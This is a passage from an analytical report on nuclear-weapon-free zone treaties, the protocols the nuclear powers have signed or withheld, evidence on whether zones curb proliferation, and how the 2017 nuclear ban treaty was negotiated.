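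If the agreement comes into force, the footnote will no longer matter much. Mauritius has been a party to the Pelindaba treaty from the start, and Article 4 obliges it to prohibit the stationing of nuclear weapons on its territory, including any it leases out. Britain has also promised under Protocol I not to contribute to any violation of the treaty. As in the other zones, submarines and bombers could still visit, but nuclear weapons could not be stored on the territory. The United States is not known to keep nuclear weapons on Diego Garcia, so it would lose only the option of storing them there, much as it has in Australia.

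### A nuclear answer to chemical weapons

The American military also objected that Protocol I of the African treaty makes no exception for a member that uses chemical or biological weapons. In 1996 American officials believed that Libya was building an underground chemical weapons plant at Tarhuna, and some of them suggested in public that only a nuclear weapon could destroy it. Libya signed the Pelindaba treaty the same month they said this. If the United States ratified the protocol, its promise not to use nuclear weapons against members would seem to cover Libya whatever Libya did.

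On the day of the signing, a White House official said that the protocol would not limit American options if a member attacked with weapons of mass destruction. The administration's lawyers could appeal to the doctrine of belligerent reprisal, under which a state may respond to an enemy's serious violation of the laws of war with an otherwise illegal act to make the enemy stop. The argument has some basis, but governments disagree about how much of the doctrine survives. It is also hard to reconcile with a promise meant to hold in wartime. A country that wants such an exception can write it into a declaration, where others can read and dispute it.

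American policy later moved closer to the terms of the African protocols. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration pledged not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear NPT members that were complying with their non-proliferation obligations, even if they attacked with chemical or biological weapons. It reserved the right to revise this pledge if biological weapons became much more dangerous. But the Senate has had the African and South Pacific protocols since 2011 without approving them.

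Britain also used to worry about chemical and biological attack, but it ratified in 2001 with a declaration that set out exceptions, and the United States could do the same. Concern about chemical weapons therefore explains why Washington hesitated in the 1990s but not the fifteen years without a vote, which probably have the same causes as the delay over the South Pacific protocols.

### Central Asia and the Tashkent treaty

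The Central Asian states avoided most of ASEAN's difficulties because they are landlocked. Their treaty covers land, inland waters and the airspace above them, and states that it does not affect any dispute over who owns them. The five governments signed it in September 2006 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests.

The United States, Britain and France objected mainly to Article 12 of the Central Asian treaty, which begins by stating that the treaty does not affect members' rights and obligations under earlier treaties. These include the Collective Security Treaty, which Russia and several other former Soviet republics concluded in Tashkent in 1992. Its parties regard an attack on one as an attack on all and promise each other military and other assistance. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan belong to it, Uzbekistan has joined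 and left twice, and Turkmenistan has never joined. The Western powers argued that Russia could use the 1992 treaty to bring nuclear weapons into the zone in a crisis. They also complained that the zone's members had not consulted them enough, and in December 2006 all three voted against a General Assembly resolution welcoming the Central Asian treaty.

The Central Asian governments pointed to the second sentence of Article 12, which requires members to take all necessary measures to carry out the treaty's purposes, mainly keeping nuclear weapons out of the region.

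The members' argument is stronger, though the Western reading was plausible. Normally, when the same states conclude two treaties that conflict, the later one prevails. The first sentence of Article 12 reverses that rule, but this matters only if the treaties conflict, and the Tashkent treaty does not mention nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan can ask Russia for help, or give it, without accepting nuclear weapons, so it can comply with both treaties. The Western powers were right, however, about a practical problem, which is that no court or inspector could overrule Moscow and a Central Asian government if they ever agreed on the wider reading.

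Belarus, which also belongs to the Tashkent treaty but not to any zone, offers some evidence of how Russia behaves. In 2023 Russia announced that it was moving tactical nuclear weapons there under a separate agreement with the Belarusian government, which had removed a commitment to nuclear-free status from its constitution the year before. Russia evidently did not think the Tashkent treaty was enough by itself, or at least preferred not to rely on it. That May the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, suggested that other countries could have nuclear weapons too if they joined his union with Russia. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, answered that his country did not need them because it had joined the NPT and the test ban treaty. He did not mention the zone treaty, which is the one that would forbid Kazakhstan to host Russian weapons.

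All five nuclear-weapon states signed the Central Asian protocol in New York on 6 May 2014, although the zone's members had not changed Article 12. Several years of consultations had made the Western governments more comfortable with the article, and the Obama administration wanted progress to report at the 2015 NPT review conference. France ratified that November, and Britain, Russia and China followed during 2015. Some added declarations about when their promises would lapse, much like those on the Latin American protocols. Obama sent the protocol to the Senate in April 2015, where the other two were already pending.

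### Which objections could be settled

| Zone | Objection and who raised it | What was at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | Exclusive economic zones and continental shelves (Western powers, Russia) | Law of the sea and naval operations | The revised protocol removes it, but no power has signed |
| Southeast Asia | No use within the zone (Western powers, Russia) | Freedom to fire from submarines and ships | The revised protocol removes it, but no power has signed |
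| Southeast Asia | Port visits (Western powers want them protected, Russia wants them to carry a penalty) | Access for American and allied ships | Unresolved because of Russia's reservation |
| Southeast Asia | South China Sea claims (China) | Sovereignty | China and ASEAN agreed on a memorandum |
| Southeast Asia | Self-defence and breaches by members (France, Britain) | Freedom to use nuclear weapons | Unresolved |
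| Africa | Diego Garcia (Britain, United States, then Russia) | Sovereignty and a military base | A footnote and conflicting declarations |
| Africa | Reply to chemical or biological attack (United States) | Freedom to use nuclear weapons | American policy changed in 2010, but the Senate has not voted |
| Central Asia | Earlier treaties (Western powers) | Possible Russian deployments | Consultations were enough for signature, with the text unchanged |

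Few of these objections are purely legal. The Western powers had a sound legal case against applying the Bangkok protocol to exclusive economic zones, but they also wanted to keep their submarines there. The argument about Article 12 was legal in form but concerned Russian weapons. China's concern about the South China Sea and Britain's about the Chagos Islands come closest to being purely legal, because both governments were protecting territorial claims, though Britain's claim also protects the base on Diego Garcia.

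Negotiators had the most success with disputes over geography, because they could shrink the area a promise covered, add a footnote or sign a memorandum without either side giving up its claims. They have not persuaded Britain, France, Russia or the United States to promise unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons against the zones' members. All four joined the African and Central Asian protocols but kept their exceptions.

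The French and British reservations of 2012 were not obviously worse than the declarations that members of other zones have tolerated. ASEAN's refusal to accept them is the main reason that its protocol has no signatures while the Central Asian one has five. Even with exceptions, a British promise would have ruled out the unprovoked use of nuclear weapons against members such as Vietnam, which have no such promise under the protocol now. But OPANAL's failure to get the Latin American declarations withdrawn gives ASEAN good reason to settle the conditions before anyone signs. ASEAN could reasonably accept the narrower ones, such as an exception for a member that builds its own bomb, and keep rejecting Russia's, which would punish members for a choice the treaty allows them to make.

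### The new UN study

Many governments hoped that the new expert study of zones, which the General Assembly ordered in resolution 79/241, would help with the protocols. Thailand and Indonesia sit on the expert group. In May 2026, ASEAN leaders welcomed the two countries' participation but cited no findings from the study. The United Nations compilation of June 2025 contains advice to the experts, not their recommendations.

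Mexico asked the experts to analyse how to get the outstanding protocols ratified and how to encourage the nuclear powers to withdraw their reservations. OPANAL wanted regular talks with those powers and regional legal studies of the disputed declarations. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research proposed that the experts reconsider the 1999 guidelines for zones and record how states negotiated each treaty, which would help the drafters of the next one.

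The nuclear powers were more careful. China urged the others to sign and ratify every protocol soon, and wanted the experts to discuss whether alliances and foreign bases undermine a zone, a question aimed at the United States. France suggested more dialogue to improve understanding of "respective security interests". Britain asked for a review of how the protocols work in practice, and said the assurances should benefit members that comply with their obligations, a condition it tried to attach to the Southeast Asian protocol. India, which cannot join any of the protocols, doubted the study would add anything to what governments had already agreed.

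The European Union encouraged the nuclear-weapon states to join protocols "drawn up following the requisite consultations". France, an EU member, complained in 2006 that the Central Asian states had not consulted it enough, and it could use this wording to make the same complaint about a future zone. Expert advice could help ASEAN and the European powers find wording that both accept, because they disagree about only a few conditions and say they want to sign. It is unlikely to help much with the three sets of protocols before the US Senate, because drafting problems are not delaying the vote there.

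## Do zones stop proliferation, or do they form where it was already unlikely?

Supporters of zones claim that the treaties restrain outside powers through their protocols and keep their own members from building nuclear weapons. The second claim could be true even if no nuclear power ever signed a protocol. No country has built a nuclear weapon while it was party to a zone treaty, but most members never tried to, and the few that had weapons or came close to having them changed course before a zone treaty bound them.

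### Who joins

Governments choose whether to join a treaty, and one that does not want nuclear weapons has little reason to refuse. Members would therefore have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaties had no effect, which social scientists call a selection problem. Tuvalu, for example, belongs to the Treaty of Rarotonga, but it would almost certainly not build a bomb without the treaty.

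*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why the NPT's effect is hard to isolate. Some countries never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, and inspections then made the weapons harder to pursue. In a few countries, one government may have joined and a later one regretted it. A treaty makes a difference only if a government wants the weapons when it joins or comes to want them later, and every government has a reason to deny that it ever did.

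The best argument for zones is that they constrain future governments. *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026) argues that zones remove nuclear weapons from the options of "future policymakers under pressure", and that people underrate this because it is "expressed through absence". *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog, 2025) similarly argues that nobody can predict a country's security decades ahead, so even a government with no interest in the bomb gives something up by renouncing it.

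That is a good reason to take zones seriously, but they would also be free of nuclear weapons if no country in them had wanted any. Samuel and colleagues consulted outside experts and officials from every zone, who know how the treaties operate but cannot observe what would have happened without them. Countries that had something to give up offer better evidence, because the order of events at least rules out some explanations.

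| Country | What it had | When it gave up the weapons or the option | Joined the NPT | Bound by its zone treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Secret enrichment plant, no weapons | 1985–1991 | 1995 | 1994 |
| Brazil | Secret military programme, no weapons | 1985–1991 | 1998 | 1994 |
| South Africa | Six nuclear devices | 1989–1991 | 1991 | 2009 |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 Soviet strategic warheads | 1992–1995 | 1994 | 2009 |

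### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were both acquiring the means to build a bomb, though neither is known to have decided to build one. Both rejected the NPT, which Argentina described as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. In 1978 Argentina's military government began building a secret plant in Patagonia to enrich uranium, a process that can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. It announced the plant in November 1983, weeks before it handed power to a civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín. Brazil's armed forces also ran a secret nuclear programme, and the air force drilled a deep shaft at a base in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test.

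By 1979, the Treaty of Tlatelolco had applied to most of Latin America for about a decade, but neither Argentina nor Brazil was bound by it. Their reconciliation began that year, when their military governments settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná River. The next year they signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Brazil returned to civilian rule in March 1985. That November, Argentine president Raúl Alfonsín and the new Brazilian president, José Sarney, set up a joint nuclear working group, and over the next few years each showed the other his country's secret enrichment plant.

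In September 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, went to the Amazon base and had the test shaft closed in front of the press. In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil created ABACC, a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. They brought in the IAEA that December. They became full parties to Tlatelolco only in 1994.

The treaty therefore did not cause the decision. Civilian rule mattered more, because elected presidents wanted control over their armed forces and had little money for secret programmes during a debt crisis. But the generals had started the reconciliation, so civilian rule only partly explains the decision.

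The Treaty of Tlatelolco probably helped Argentina and Brazil make their renunciation of nuclear weapons permanent. Brazil told the United Nations in 2025 that the treaty had influenced the 1991 agreement that created ABACC, the two countries' joint nuclear inspection agency, and stressed that Tlatelolco's obligations apply equally to every member. Brazil first proposed the zone, so it has an interest in crediting the treaty. But both countries accepted Tlatelolco before the NPT, Brazil by four years. The zone let them renounce nuclear weapons without first accepting the NPT, which they had called unfair for 25 years.

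It is hard to tell how much that commitment has restrained anyone since. In 2009 Brazil's vice-president, José Alencar, said that nuclear weapons would deter attack and earn the country more respect. The government said he was speaking for himself, and nothing came of it. By then a Brazilian bomb would have violated the NPT, the agreement with Argentina and Brazil's own constitution as well as Tlatelolco, so the zone's effect cannot be separated from theirs.

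### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It completed six devices between 1979 and 1989 and had begun a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme soon after he took office in September 1989. Technicians had taken the devices apart by mid-1991, and South Africa joined the NPT that July. De Klerk first told the public about the weapons in March 1993.

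The Treaty of Pelindaba cannot explain why South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, since experts began drafting it only in 1991, too late to influence that decision. Earlier African calls for a nuclear-free continent had not stopped South Africa from building the weapons. It gave them up when its security improved and isolation became its larger problem. Cuban troops, whom South African forces had fought in Angola, were leaving that country under a December 1988 agreement, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in the region. Critics also suspect that white officials did not want to leave a bomb to a government led by Nelson Mandela.

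South Africa's disarmament made the African zone possible. Article 6 of the Pelindaba treaty obliges members to declare and destroy any nuclear device they built before it came into force, which applies only to South Africa, and South Africa had already complied. The treaty also bans research on nuclear explosives, which the NPT does not mention, and requires a year's notice before leaving, compared with three months under the NPT. South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium from its devices, the ingredient that takes the longest to make, so the longer notice period would give other governments more time to react if it decided to build weapons again.

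Signing a zone treaty did not stop Libya from pursuing nuclear weapons. It signed the Pelindaba treaty in April 1996, and within about a year it was buying enrichment equipment from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It was also violating the NPT, which it had ratified in 1975. Muammar Gaddafi's government gave up the programme in December 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain, and ratified the zone treaty in 2005. Pelindaba was not yet in force, as supporters of zones can fairly point out, but inspections under it would probably not have exposed the programme any sooner, because it relies on the same IAEA inspectors who had missed the programme under the NPT.

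### Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left about 1,400 strategic warheads in Kazakhstan. This was one of the largest arsenals in the world by number, but Moscow kept launch control, and Kazakhstan could not easily have maintained the weapons. President Nursultan Nazarbayev sent mixed signals for several months, then agreed in May 1992 that Kazakhstan would join the NPT as a country without nuclear weapons. It joined in February 1994, and in December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain gave it written security assurances. The United States helped pay to remove the warheads, and the last ones left in April 1995.

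Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, proposed a Central Asian zone in 1993, after Kazakhstan had promised to give up its nuclear weapons. The five governments signed the treaty eleven years after the last warhead left Kazakhstan, so it formalized a decision that Kazakhstan had already carried out. Anger about Soviet testing probably contributed to both the disarmament and the zone, since a mass protest movement had led Nazarbayev to close the Semipalatinsk test site in August 1991.

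Samuel and colleagues note that the Central Asian treaty is the only zone treaty that requires every member to conclude an additional protocol with the IAEA, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activity. Its ban on hosting foreign nuclear weapons may matter too. Belarus gave up its Soviet warheads in the same years as Kazakhstan but joined no zone, and it now hosts Russian weapons. The comparison is suggestive at most, because Belarus depends far more heavily on Moscow and Kazakhstan has shown no wish to host them.

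### What the statistics can show

Political scientists have tried to measure the effect of the NPT across many countries. Of the 13 quantitative studies that CSIS describes, six found that members were less likely to seek or build nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The data are poor because governments hide their programmes, and researchers disagree about when many of them began and ended. Few countries have built the bomb, so recoding a handful of cases can change the result.

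*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) is the most serious attempt to deal with selection. Using one observation per country per year, it estimates how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, then matches members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. A difference in later behaviour is easier to attribute to the treaty when both countries were about equally likely to join. In the matched data, non-members had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members.

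The method can match countries only on what researchers can observe. A government's private wish for the bomb matters most, but the government also has the most reason to conceal it. According to CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the result. The study is therefore strong evidence that the NPT reduced proliferation. The sixfold figure is less certain, because a smaller hidden factor could still account for part of the gap.

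No comparable test of zones appears to exist. Researchers have studied why countries ratify zone treaties and found that regional norms help to explain it, but this work did not measure the effect of joining. Measuring that effect would be very difficult. Nearly every zone member also belongs to the NPT, so there are few countries where a zone's effect can be observed separately. Colombia was bound by Tlatelolco for about fourteen years before it joined the NPT in 1986, but it had no weapons programme for either treaty to restrain. And if NPT members already pursue nuclear weapons in only about one year in ninety, a zone has little left to prevent, and there would be very few cases in which to detect its effect.

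Applying the NPT result to zones would also be a mistake. Another article in the series, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, reports the argument that the NPT works partly by reducing uncertainty about what other countries are doing, which gives countries more to lose by cheating. Zones get most of their information from the same IAEA inspections, so they probably add little, except where they forbid things the NPT allows, such as hosting an ally's weapons.

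### Zones that never formed

The Global Research Institute's *Input on UN Resolution 79/241* (2025) asked the experts on the new UN study to explain why some proposed zones succeeded and many failed. If zones form wherever no state wants to build nuclear weapons, proposals should have failed only in regions where some state did. This is true of the failures in South Asia and the Middle East, but not of those in Europe.

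At the United Nations in October 1957, Poland's foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, made the best-known early proposal for a nuclear-weapon-free zone. He wanted Poland, Czechoslovakia and both German states to ban the making and stationing of nuclear weapons, and he later added ground and air inspections. NATO governments refused, even though Rapacki revised the plan to include cuts in conventional forces. The United States already had nuclear weapons in West Germany and was counting on them to offset the larger Soviet army. The West German government also feared that the plan would amount to recognising East Germany. In March 2025, however, Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, asked the United States to station nuclear weapons in Poland.

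Finland's president, Urho Kekkonen, proposed a Nordic zone in 1963, but the region's low risk of proliferation was not enough to produce a treaty. None of the Nordic countries had nuclear weapons or hosted them in peacetime, and Sweden gave up its weapons research programme by the end of the decade without a zone. But Denmark and Norway belonged to NATO and wanted to be able to accept American nuclear weapons in a war. They also complained that the zone would restrict them while leaving the large Soviet arsenal in place just across the border on the Kola Peninsula. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO.

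Austria and Switzerland commissioned a German peace research institute to study a European zone, and the institute presented its study in 2014 and 2015. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Austria told the United Nations that such a zone "may not appear to be a feasible prospect for the foreseeable future".

Pakistan proposed a South Asian zone in 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear explosion. The General Assembly endorsed the idea year after year. India objected that it could not separate its security from that of China, which had nuclear weapons and would have been outside the zone. Pakistan's sincerity is doubtful, since it had started its own weapons programme in 1972. It may have proposed the zone partly because it expected India to refuse. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which ended any realistic prospect of a zone.

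### The Middle East

Egypt and the Shah's Iran proposed a Middle East zone in 1974. Israel already had nuclear weapons, although it has never acknowledged them. In 1990 Egypt widened the proposal to cover chemical and biological weapons, which several Arab states and Iran were thought to have or want. Arab governments say Israel should join the NPT and open its facilities to inspectors. Israel says regional peace has to come first, and points out that Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they belonged to the NPT.

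In 1995, to win Arab support for extending the NPT indefinitely, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East zone. NPT members agreed in 2010 to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but the organisers never convened it. The 2015 NPT review conference then collapsed when the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a deadline for holding it. In a statement reported in the Oman Observer's *Establishing nuclear-weapon-free zone in Middle East enhances security* (2024), Oman accused two of the resolution's sponsors of blocking the 2015 conference "in favour of Israel". Arab governments have a fair complaint, since the extension they traded for the resolution is permanent and they have received very little in return.

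They took the question to the General Assembly in 2018. In a decision reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Assembly told the UN secretary-general to convene a week-long conference every year until the participants have finished a treaty. The first session met in November 2019. At the sixth, in November 2025, 22 of the 24 invited members took part, according to UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East*. Israel and Comoros were absent, and the United States was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that did not send observers.

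The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records that the General Assembly's 2025 resolution in favour of a Middle East zone passed by 173 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions. A companion resolution on the risk of proliferation in the region, which has traditionally pressed Israel to join the NPT, passed by 145 to 6, with 30 abstentions. Many governments support the zone in principle but are reluctant to single out Israel, which would have to disarm for the zone to exist.

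The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has made a Middle East zone even less likely. It followed their bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, helped attack a member of the treaty that has none. A promise not to use nuclear weapons would not have protected Iran from conventional bombs, and some of its leaders may conclude that only nuclear weapons of their own would have. Israel may see more reason to rely on force than on inspectors.

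The diplomacy has continued anyway. Muscat Daily's *Oman pushes for Middle East free of nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that delegates at preparatory talks in September discussed what institutions a treaty would need and what they could borrow from existing zones. The Oman Observer's *Oman chairs conference on ME zone free of WMD* (2026) reports that the conference's seventh session was under way in New York on 17 November. This work could save time if the politics change, but without Israel the delegates cannot settle the main dispute, which is whether disarmament or peace comes first.

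### What the failures share

In each region where a proposed zone failed, some government was counting on nuclear weapons, its own or an ally's, to protect it from a particular enemy nearby. NATO was counting on them against the Soviet Union, India against China, and Israel against its neighbours. By the time the five successful treaties opened for signature, this was no longer true inside their regions. The Soviet Union had removed its missiles from Cuba, South Africa had dismantled its devices, and Russia had taken back the warheads in Kazakhstan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that Cold War rivalries delayed the Southeast Asian zone and that the Central Asian one came as those rivalries ended.

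Australia is a partial exception, since it relied on American nuclear weapons when it joined the South Pacific zone. But it had no hostile army on its border, and the United States could protect it without basing the weapons there. Norway could not be as sure of being protected without nuclear weapons on its territory.

Brazil suggests that negotiators of a Middle East treaty could learn from Tlatelolco, including from the waiver that let willing countries start without the rest. The waiver worked because Mexico gained something from a treaty with its smaller neighbours and lost little by waiting for Brazil and Argentina to join. Arab states would gain less from a zone without Israel. Most of them have already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so they would be accepting further limits while Israel kept the region's only nuclear arsenal. Egypt hosted the signing of the African treaty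 in 1996 but did not ratify it for decades, largely because Israel remained outside the NPT. A partial zone might still be useful for inspecting Iran and its Arab neighbours, if Iran joined, but it would not cover the Israeli weapons that led Egypt and Iran to propose a zone in 1974.

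## How was a global ban negotiated without the nuclear powers?

Proposals for zones in Europe, South Asia and the Middle East failed because some government in each region was counting on nuclear weapons. A worldwide treaty would face the same obstacle if it needed the consent of every such government. Between 2010 and 2017, a group of countries without nuclear weapons gradually accepted the idea of proceeding without that consent. They chose a short treaty that could be written without the nuclear powers' help, and negotiated it in a forum where those powers had no veto. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it.

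### A phrase in the 2010 NPT document

By 2010 the promise in Article VI of the NPT to negotiate disarmament was forty years old. That year's review conference agreed on 64 actions, but those on disarmament set no deadline for eliminating weapons. In its final document, the conference also expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons" and reaffirmed that states must always obey international humanitarian law, which limits how they may fight wars. Switzerland had pushed for this wording. Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), had made a public appeal on the same theme two weeks before the conference opened.

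Potter (2017), in *Disarmament Diplomacy and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, argues that this "little-noticed phrase" laid the foundation for the ban. The conference worked by consensus, so the five nuclear-weapon states had accepted the phrase, and they probably thought it harmless. But it gave other governments a subject they could take up by themselves. Only the United States and Russia could negotiate cuts in their arsenals, while any country could ask what a nuclear explosion would do to its people and whether anyone could help them.

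### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Norway, a NATO member, held the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013, and 127 governments attended. Relief agencies presented the most important finding, that no country or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion in a populated area. The International Committee of the Red Cross has since repeated that most countries have no feasible way to help a large share of the survivors while protecting the rescuers. It also reported that Japanese Red Cross hospitals were still treating people for cancers caused by the 1945 bombings.

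Mexico hosted the second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, and 146 governments attended. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke, and researchers described how smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests far from a war. By one estimate, a war between India and Pakistan could put two billion people at risk of famine, but that figure depends on how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere, which scientists still dispute. The finding about emergency relief is more reliable, because it only requires comparing the likely number of burn victims with the number of hospital beds. The Mexican chairman concluded that it was time to negotiate a legally binding agreement.

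Austria held the third conference in Vienna that December. Delegates from 158 governments heard from people exposed to nuclear tests and from experts on accidents and false alarms.

The five nuclear-weapon states jointly stayed away from Oslo, saying the conference would divert attention from practical steps. They also skipped Nayarit, but the United States and Britain went to Vienna. India and Pakistan attended all three conferences. The meetings went ahead despite the boycott, which left most of the nuclear powers without a say in the conclusions.

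Norway lost interest in the initiative after its government changed in late 2013, and later opposed the ban. The initiative survived because Mexico and Austria, which had no nuclear ally to consider, took it over.

### The Humanitarian Pledge

At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons outright, but none did the same for nuclear weapons. Because the pledge was a national statement, the conference did not have to agree on it, and other governments could join one at a time. By the end of the NPT review conference in May 2015, more than 100 had done so, and the text became known as the Humanitarian Pledge. The total eventually reached 127.

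The pledge's wording left open what should fill the gap, so supporters of different treaties could sign. Many US allies denied that there was a gap. They argued that the NPT was a sufficient legal basis for disarmament, and that the security conditions that would let countries disarm were missing. The NPT does contain a duty to negotiate, but it prohibits nuclear weapons only for members that do not have them, and the pledge's supporters objected to that difference.

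### A short ban or a full convention

In December 2015 the General Assembly set up a working group, open to all countries, to look for "effective legal measures". It met in Geneva for up to 15 days during 2016 under Thani Thongphakdi, a Thai ambassador. None of the nuclear-armed states came. Rauf's *Initiatives and multilateral treaties on nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and arms control* describes the four approaches the group discussed.

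| Approach | What countries would agree | Role of the nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive convention | A ban, plus detailed rules for destroying arsenals and checking the result | All must take part from the start |
| Ban treaty | The basic prohibitions and the goal of elimination, with the details left for later | None needs to take part at first |
| Framework agreement | Key prohibitions, followed by separate protocols on elimination | No timetable required |
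| Building blocks | Many smaller steps, with a convention only after arsenals have shrunk to a minimum | Their agreement sets the pace |

Disarmament campaigners had favoured the comprehensive convention for years. Lawyers and scientists drafted a model in 1997, and Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations. It would have required warheads to be taken off alert, removed from their missiles and destroyed in stages, with an international agency inspecting each stage. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that grew out of a doctors' movement in Australia, started in 2007 and initially promoted this convention.

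The proposed nuclear weapons convention would have done far more than a short treaty banning the weapons, but it could not be negotiated without the nuclear powers. They would have had to explain how to dismantle their weapons without revealing the designs, and to accept inspectors. They had no intention of taking part, so a government that insisted on the convention was in practice agreeing to wait for them. ICAN switched to campaigning for the short ban in the early 2010s, partly on the model of the campaign against landmines.

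Supporters of the ban argued that prohibition normally comes before elimination. Thomas Hajnoczi, an Austrian ambassador, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2016 that no similar treaty had started with every country as a member, and that a ban would lay the basis for a verified system of disarmament later. Chemical weapons followed that order. Governments banned their use in 1925, long before agreeing to destroy them in the 1990s. But the United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks, helped write the later convention. The chemical example therefore suggests that a ban can come first, but it does not show that elimination will follow if the countries that own the weapons reject the ban.

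Opponents thought a ban without the nuclear-armed states would be close to useless. John Quinn, an Australian ambassador, said it "would not rid us of one nuclear weapon" (Reif, 2016, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*). The American ambassador, Robert Wood, asked whether it would lead to real reductions or be a treaty for "political, not practical effect", and warned that it could split the international community.

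Quinn was right about the immediate effect, and the sponsors did not claim otherwise. But the building-blocks approach, which Australia and most NATO members preferred, let one unwilling government postpone talks on a convention forever, because the talks could begin only when all states considered a world without nuclear weapons achievable. Opponents of the ban could cite past cuts in the American and Russian arsenals as evidence that gradual steps worked, but they could offer countries without nuclear weapons nothing to do except encourage the next cut. This is probably why the ban won so much support.

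Mexico, Brazil, Indonesia, Zambia and other countries from the existing nuclear-weapon-free zones proposed in Geneva that negotiations on a ban start in 2017. By August at least 107 countries supported talks. According to Rauf, delegates understood on the last day that they could adopt a compromise report without a vote. Australia then demanded a vote, and Guatemala responded with an amendment that made the report's recommendation for negotiations in 2017 unequivocal. The majority passed the amendment and adopted the report by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. Many supporters were evidently absent, but Australia's demand still gave the campaign a stronger mandate than the compromise would have.

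### A forum without a veto

Such talks would usually have taken place in the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-country body in Geneva. It works by consensus, and all nine nuclear-armed states are members, so any of them can stop a negotiation before it begins. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI noted in its review of 2017 that the Conference had not adopted a programme of work since 2009. *States divided on nuclear disarmament* (Jane's Intelligence Review, 2016) called the Conference "moribund".

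The General Assembly decides most questions by simple majority and important ones by two thirds of the countries that vote for or against, and no country has a veto. When Australia took the test-ban treaty to the Assembly in 1996, negotiators in the Conference on Disarmament had already written the text with the nuclear powers. The sponsors of the ban instead wanted to negotiate the treaty itself under the Assembly's rules.

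Another vote in the autumn of 2016 shows how much the forum mattered. The Assembly's disarmament committee asked the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate a treaty against the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Controversial Nuclear Ban Talks to Begin*, the request passed by 128 to 50, with 8 abstentions, and China and India voted in favour. It won more votes than the resolution on the ban, but the Conference could not agree to start negotiations.

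In 2015 the five nuclear-weapon states said they could consider a working group if it decided by consensus. After the Geneva vote, the US State Department rejected the group's report because it lacked consensus, as ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 33* reported. Requiring consensus would have let the governments most opposed to a ban block it, though consensus can be a sensible rule when a treaty needs every major power to work.

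The committee approved the ban resolution on 27 October 2016, and the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 71/258 on 23 December. Its text, the UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2017), called a conference to write a binding ban on nuclear weapons, as a step "towards their total elimination". The conference would follow the Assembly's rules unless it agreed otherwise, and international organisations and campaign groups could contribute. The resolution acknowledged that destroying the weapons would need further measures. It also set dates for the talks, which were to end on 7 July 2017. The Arms Control Association's *States Seek Ban Treaty by Summer* (2017) pointed out that delegates would need a new resolution if they overran, so they had a strong reason to keep the text short.

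| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | General Assembly creates the working group | 138 | 12 | 34 |
| August 2016 | Working group recommends negotiations | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| October 2016 | Disarmament committee approves negotiations | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| December 2016 | General Assembly adopts resolution 71/258 | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| July 2017 | Conference adopts the treaty | 122 | 1 | 1 |

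The opponents never came near the third of the votes they would have needed to block the resolution. Majority voting could produce a treaty text, but it could not make any state join. The Assembly had always had the power to call such a conference, but governments had seen little point in doing so without the nuclear powers. The three humanitarian conferences changed that by getting more than a hundred governments used to meeting without most of the nuclear powers.

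### The six sponsors and the campaigners

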